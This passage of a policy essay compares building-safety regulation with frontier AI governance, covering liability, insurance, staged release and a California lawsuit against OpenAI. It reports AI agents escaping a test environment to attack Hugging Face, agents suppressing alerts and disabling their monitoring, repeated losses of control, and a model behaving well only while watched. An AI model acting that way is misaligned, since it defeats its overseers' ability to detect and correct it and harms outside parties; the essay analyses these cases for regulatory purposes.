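| Scale of harm | Many separate losses | Possibly one shared catastrophe | Riskier |
| State interest | Governments want cheap, plentiful housing | Governments want growth and security | Riskier on balance |
| Feedback | Leaks took years to show | Common faults show quickly; some disasters would give no early sign | Safer for common faults; riskier for rare disasters |
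| Liability | Builders disappeared and councils paid | Developers are rich, but not rich enough for a catastrophe | Safer for moderate losses; riskier for extreme ones |

### A few expert firms without proven methods

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten and the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A large New Zealand building site could have more than 50 subcontractors, and the architect at Grenfell Tower had no significant experience of cladding high-rise homes. A project at a frontier developer is much less likely to fail for lack of anyone who understands the product.

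A firm's expertise is less reassuring if the firm wants to mislead. Kingspan and the diesel engine makers knew their products well and used that knowledge to get the results they wanted. Seven companies made almost all US heavy-duty diesel engines, so in market concentration the engine industry resembles frontier AI more closely than house-building does.

The problem of many small firms also arises after a model's release, when other companies build products on it. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a system's capabilities and risks depend increasingly on "scaffolding", the software around the model, and on the computing power used to run it. A safety case for the virus model might be sound for the developer's own chat service but fail for a start-up's laboratory assistant, just as a foam that passed in one wall could burn in another.

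A council that doubted a face-sealed wall could have refused it, and the builder could have used an older design with decades of experience behind it. A regulator that refuses the virus model has no list of proven safeguards to offer instead. The nearest equivalent is the developer's previous model, which at least has a record of use, but the developer would lose whatever advantage the new model offers by going back to it. The regulator also has no trusted design to compare the new one with.

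That makes outcome-based rules riskier, but it doesn't make prescriptive rules much better, because whoever wrote the list of required methods would know just as little. Other industries can supply part of the list. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points to the aviation standard DO-178C, which requires engineers to document software throughout its life. A similar standard could specify what an AI developer should record, but not which filters would stop a novice from making a virus.

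### Fast replacement and quick withdrawal

In June 2026 OpenAI was waiting for approval to release GPT-5.6, and it planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. At that pace, developers have frequent chances to correct faults, so faulty models need not accumulate as leaky homes did for more than a decade. But evidence about one model may not hold for its successor, and reviewers who need months to assess a model may finish when few people still use it.

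Rapid change also makes specific rules outdated. California's SB 1047 would have covered models based on the computation used to train them. In September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed it, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, because much of its ability came from newer training methods and from extra computation while answering. The threshold would only have determined which models the bill covered, but a required safety method could become obsolete in the same way. Rapid change is therefore a reason to prefer outcome-based rules to prescriptive ones, even though it makes outcome-based rules harder to enforce.

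A wrong approval is easier to correct for a hosted model than for a building. When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can switch it off for every customer at once, as Anthropic did with two models in June. Many blocks of flats still have unsafe cladding nine years after the Grenfell fire.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, the model is harder to control than a building. Anyone with a copy can run the model and try to remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall every copy. The same problem arises if someone steals the weights of a hosted model.

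Withdrawing a model also cannot prevent harm that occurs before its release. The models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental versions in testing, so there was no product to withdraw. Kierans and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight. If a rule required a safety argument only at release, the argument would come too late to address these risks.

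### One disaster instead of many losses

New Zealand's leaky homes failed one at a time over many years. The authorities could have learned from the first thousand failures and prevented many of the rest, though they were slow to do so.

A regulator can learn by accepting some errors and then tightening its standard only if those errors are survivable, and a catastrophe involving AI might not be. Anthropic itself tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

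Many AI harms do resemble leaky homes, because they affect people separately. In a lawsuit filed in June 2026, Florida cites the suicide of a 16-year-old after long conversations with ChatGPT, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Regulators can compare such cases and look for patterns. The scale of possible harm makes outcome-based rules riskier mainly for dangers like that posed by the virus model.

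### What governments want from the technology

Governments have their own interests in building. British ministers put deregulation ahead of fire safety before Grenfell, and ministers now want 1.5 million new homes. Governments also want economic growth from AI, but they see it as a source of advantage over rival countries as well. A government that holds back a domestic model may worry that a foreign one will overtake it. This worry has some basis, since Ball and Ramakrishnan note that competitors including the Chinese company DeepSeek replicated the approach behind OpenAI's o1. It puts pressure on a regulator to accept a weak argument.

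Governments also have a security reason to examine frontier models closely. The US government is building classified tests of models' hacking abilities and has already used export controls against Anthropic's models. England's building department, by comparison, did not publish the alarming result of its cladding test. But the US tests cover only cyber capabilities. A government may carefully examine whatever threatens its security agencies' work and be more lenient about everything else, so state interest probably makes outcome-based rules riskier on balance.

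### What incident reports and staged release reveal

New Zealand's Hunn report appeared nine years after the new building code took effect. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face the same month it happened, METR published an investigation in August, and California sued in November. Feedback was faster in the AI case because the victim was a technology company with strong reasons to notice the intrusion and complain.

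OpenAI, the developer, was slower to notice the attack. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of it from Hugging Face days later. California alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped the test environment. A legal duty to report an incident within 72 hours or 15 days achieves little if the developer does not know the incident has happened.

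California also alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident. OpenAI replies that it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected.

AI agents may be able to disable the systems that monitor them. Building inspectors never faced this problem, because damp hidden behind cladding cannot switch off a moisture sensor. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

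Other incidents have become public since July. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other nonprofits joined, lists unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It cites reports that developers were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous attacks and similar events. The count may have risen because models were misbehaving more or because companies had begun to look harder. To tell which, a regulator would need to know how many test runs each company had searched, and how thoroughly.

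Staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a small group before everyone else, works well for finding common faults. If 10,000 people each use a new model 20 times, a fault that appears once in every 100,000 uses has about an 86% chance of appearing at least once, though someone still has to recognise it.

If one user in ten million would try to make a virus, the chance that the first 10,000 users include such a person is about 0.1%. The chance is lower still if the developer starts with trusted partners, because they are the people least likely to misuse the model. A trial of a new wall has a similar weakness if the manufacturer sends its best installers to build it.

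Even a long record without disasters proves little about very rare ones. In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues treated a one in ten million chance per year of a model causing 1,000 or more deaths as unacceptable. If disasters strike at random, we would need about 30 million years without one to be 95% confident that the true rate was below that. Evidence about such risks therefore has to come mostly from tests and arguments.

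Some severe harms might give no warning. A person who got useful help with a virus could work quietly until the attack, and a model that can detect when it is being watched could behave well until monitoring stops. Near misses, such as failed attempts to get past a filter, can reveal part of the danger, but only if someone records them. The setting that disabled Anthropic's filters also turned off logging.

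### Who could pay for a large loss

Neither the EU nor the United States has a liability law specifically for frontier AI. The EU abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025, and SB 1047, which would have let California seek damages for critical harms, never became law. Victims must therefore rely on general law, such as negligence law.

US courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, even if most of an industry does less. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat operator breached its duty of care by not having a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but it would have cost little compared with the lost cargo. They argue that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force because courts can use them as evidence of reasonable practice. An AI developer might therefore be liable for omitting a cheap safeguard, even if its competitors omitted it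 too.

Winning a case is worth little if the defendant cannot pay. Owners of leaky homes often found that the builder's company no longer existed, so councils had to pay. Anthropic could pay a great deal. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares to the public, reports that it had $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* reports that the company's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026), but the whole settlement was only about 1% of the $131 billion.

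The same $131 billion would cover about 13% of a $1 trillion disaster. This shortfall leaves victims unpaid and weakens the deterrent. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 billion a year and cuts the annual chance of such a disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It would save society an average of $5 billion a year. But it would save a developer that can lose at most $131 billion only about $0.66 billion a year, which is less than the safeguard costs. The developer would also lose its future profits in a disaster, so it has more reason to be careful than this calculation implies, but it still cannot lose more than it is worth.

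Insurers do not fill the gap. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that a severe incident could be too large or too unfamiliar for all insurers combined to cover (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). In July, insurers already appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risks (Jergler, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026).

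Insurers may return to covering ordinary AI losses, as they did with cyberattacks. LawAI explains that early cyber insurers had little data because most organisations did not have to report attacks and preferred to keep them quiet. According to the news site Semafor, insurers suffered large losses in the 2010s and then adapted, partly by raising premiums and narrowing their cover. Mandatory AI incident reports could shorten this process. The start-ups now offering AI insurance could spread good safety practices among their customers, or their checks could turn into box-ticking, a possibility raised by a LawAI contributor who works for one of them.

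Insurers have no claims data for a catastrophe that has never happened. An essay in the newsletter AI Frontiers proposes copying a US terrorism insurance programme that describes an imagined attack, such as a bomb that destroys much of a port, and asks insurers to estimate the total losses. Such estimates could show how far the losses from an AI disaster would exceed developers' assets, but not how likely the disaster is.

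The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the US nuclear industry's liability for an accident to the maximum insurance available to it. The Act is meant to get money to victims quickly, but Kierans and colleagues point out that capping liability doesn't limit the harm an accident can cause. They suggest that similar caps could encourage AI developers to accept certification. But a certified developer with capped liability would have less to lose from a disaster, so the certifier would have to be rigorous enough to make up for the weaker deterrent.

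### What California's suit may test

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition claim alleges in part that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. The state could make similar allegations under SB 53.

The nuisance claim could go further than SB 53 allows. To decide whether OpenAI's testing endangered the public, a judge might have to consider whether its safeguards were adequate as well as whether it kept its promises. The judge would then apply something like a functional requirement after the event, with no official guidance on how to meet it. A ruling could also clarify whether a developer is responsible for experiments on models it has not released.

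OpenAI argues that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The tugboat case suggests that the problem being common across the industry would be a weak defence to a negligence claim, but California has not based its case on negligence.

The financial stakes depend on how the court counts violations. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that California wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. If each of 80 losses of control counted once, a defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Counting every customer who received a misleading assurance could make the total far larger. California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices and change how it works, and such an order could matter more than the penalties.

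The case will not show whether a developer could compensate the victims of a catastrophe, because nobody has alleged a loss that large. It may not produce a ruling if OpenAI settles, as the diesel engine makers did.

### Whether the comparison is too loose

A sceptic could conclude from these differences that buildings are a poor guide to AI policy. A frontier model has countless uses, while a wall has only a few known purposes. Engineers can also open up a wall to find out why it failed, but even a model's developer often cannot explain its behaviour. Kierans and colleagues cite a similar objection to comparing AI with nuclear weapons, which have centralised control and clear physical constraints that AI lacks.

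The choice of precedent can also be biased. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers had mostly chosen case studies for advanced AI by intuition. The paper instead scored US federal agencies on five measures, including expertise and enforcement against powerful companies, and the EPA scored well above the rest. This search could not have selected building control, because no US federal agency is responsible for it. The New Zealand and Grenfell cases are well documented because they went badly, so they cannot show how often outcome-based rules fail.

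The comparison concerns how institutions check claims more than the products themselves, and similar mistakes do appear with very different products. The EPA, the agency that scored highest, accepted laboratory results from engines that polluted far more on the road. Auditors in Gujarat reported false readings for the plants that paid them. In its safety argument, Anthropic assumed that its filters covered all the traffic that mattered, much as councils assumed that evidence about a panel also applied to the joints around it.

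This reply is convincing about how checking goes wrong, but it does not apply to how often that happens, how soon anyone finds out or how much the damage costs, because these depend heavily on the product. New Zealand's NZ$11.3 billion repair bill therefore cannot be used to estimate the cost of a badly designed AI rule.

Kierans and colleagues favour matching each legal tool to the kind of harm it handles best, rather than copying one industry's whole system. Under that approach, building regulation is a reasonable precedent for frequent harms that regulators can learn from, while nuclear regulation is a closer one for rare catastrophes. But the nuclear industry has also had trouble with checking. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, which let critical safety problems persist despite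 formal compliance.
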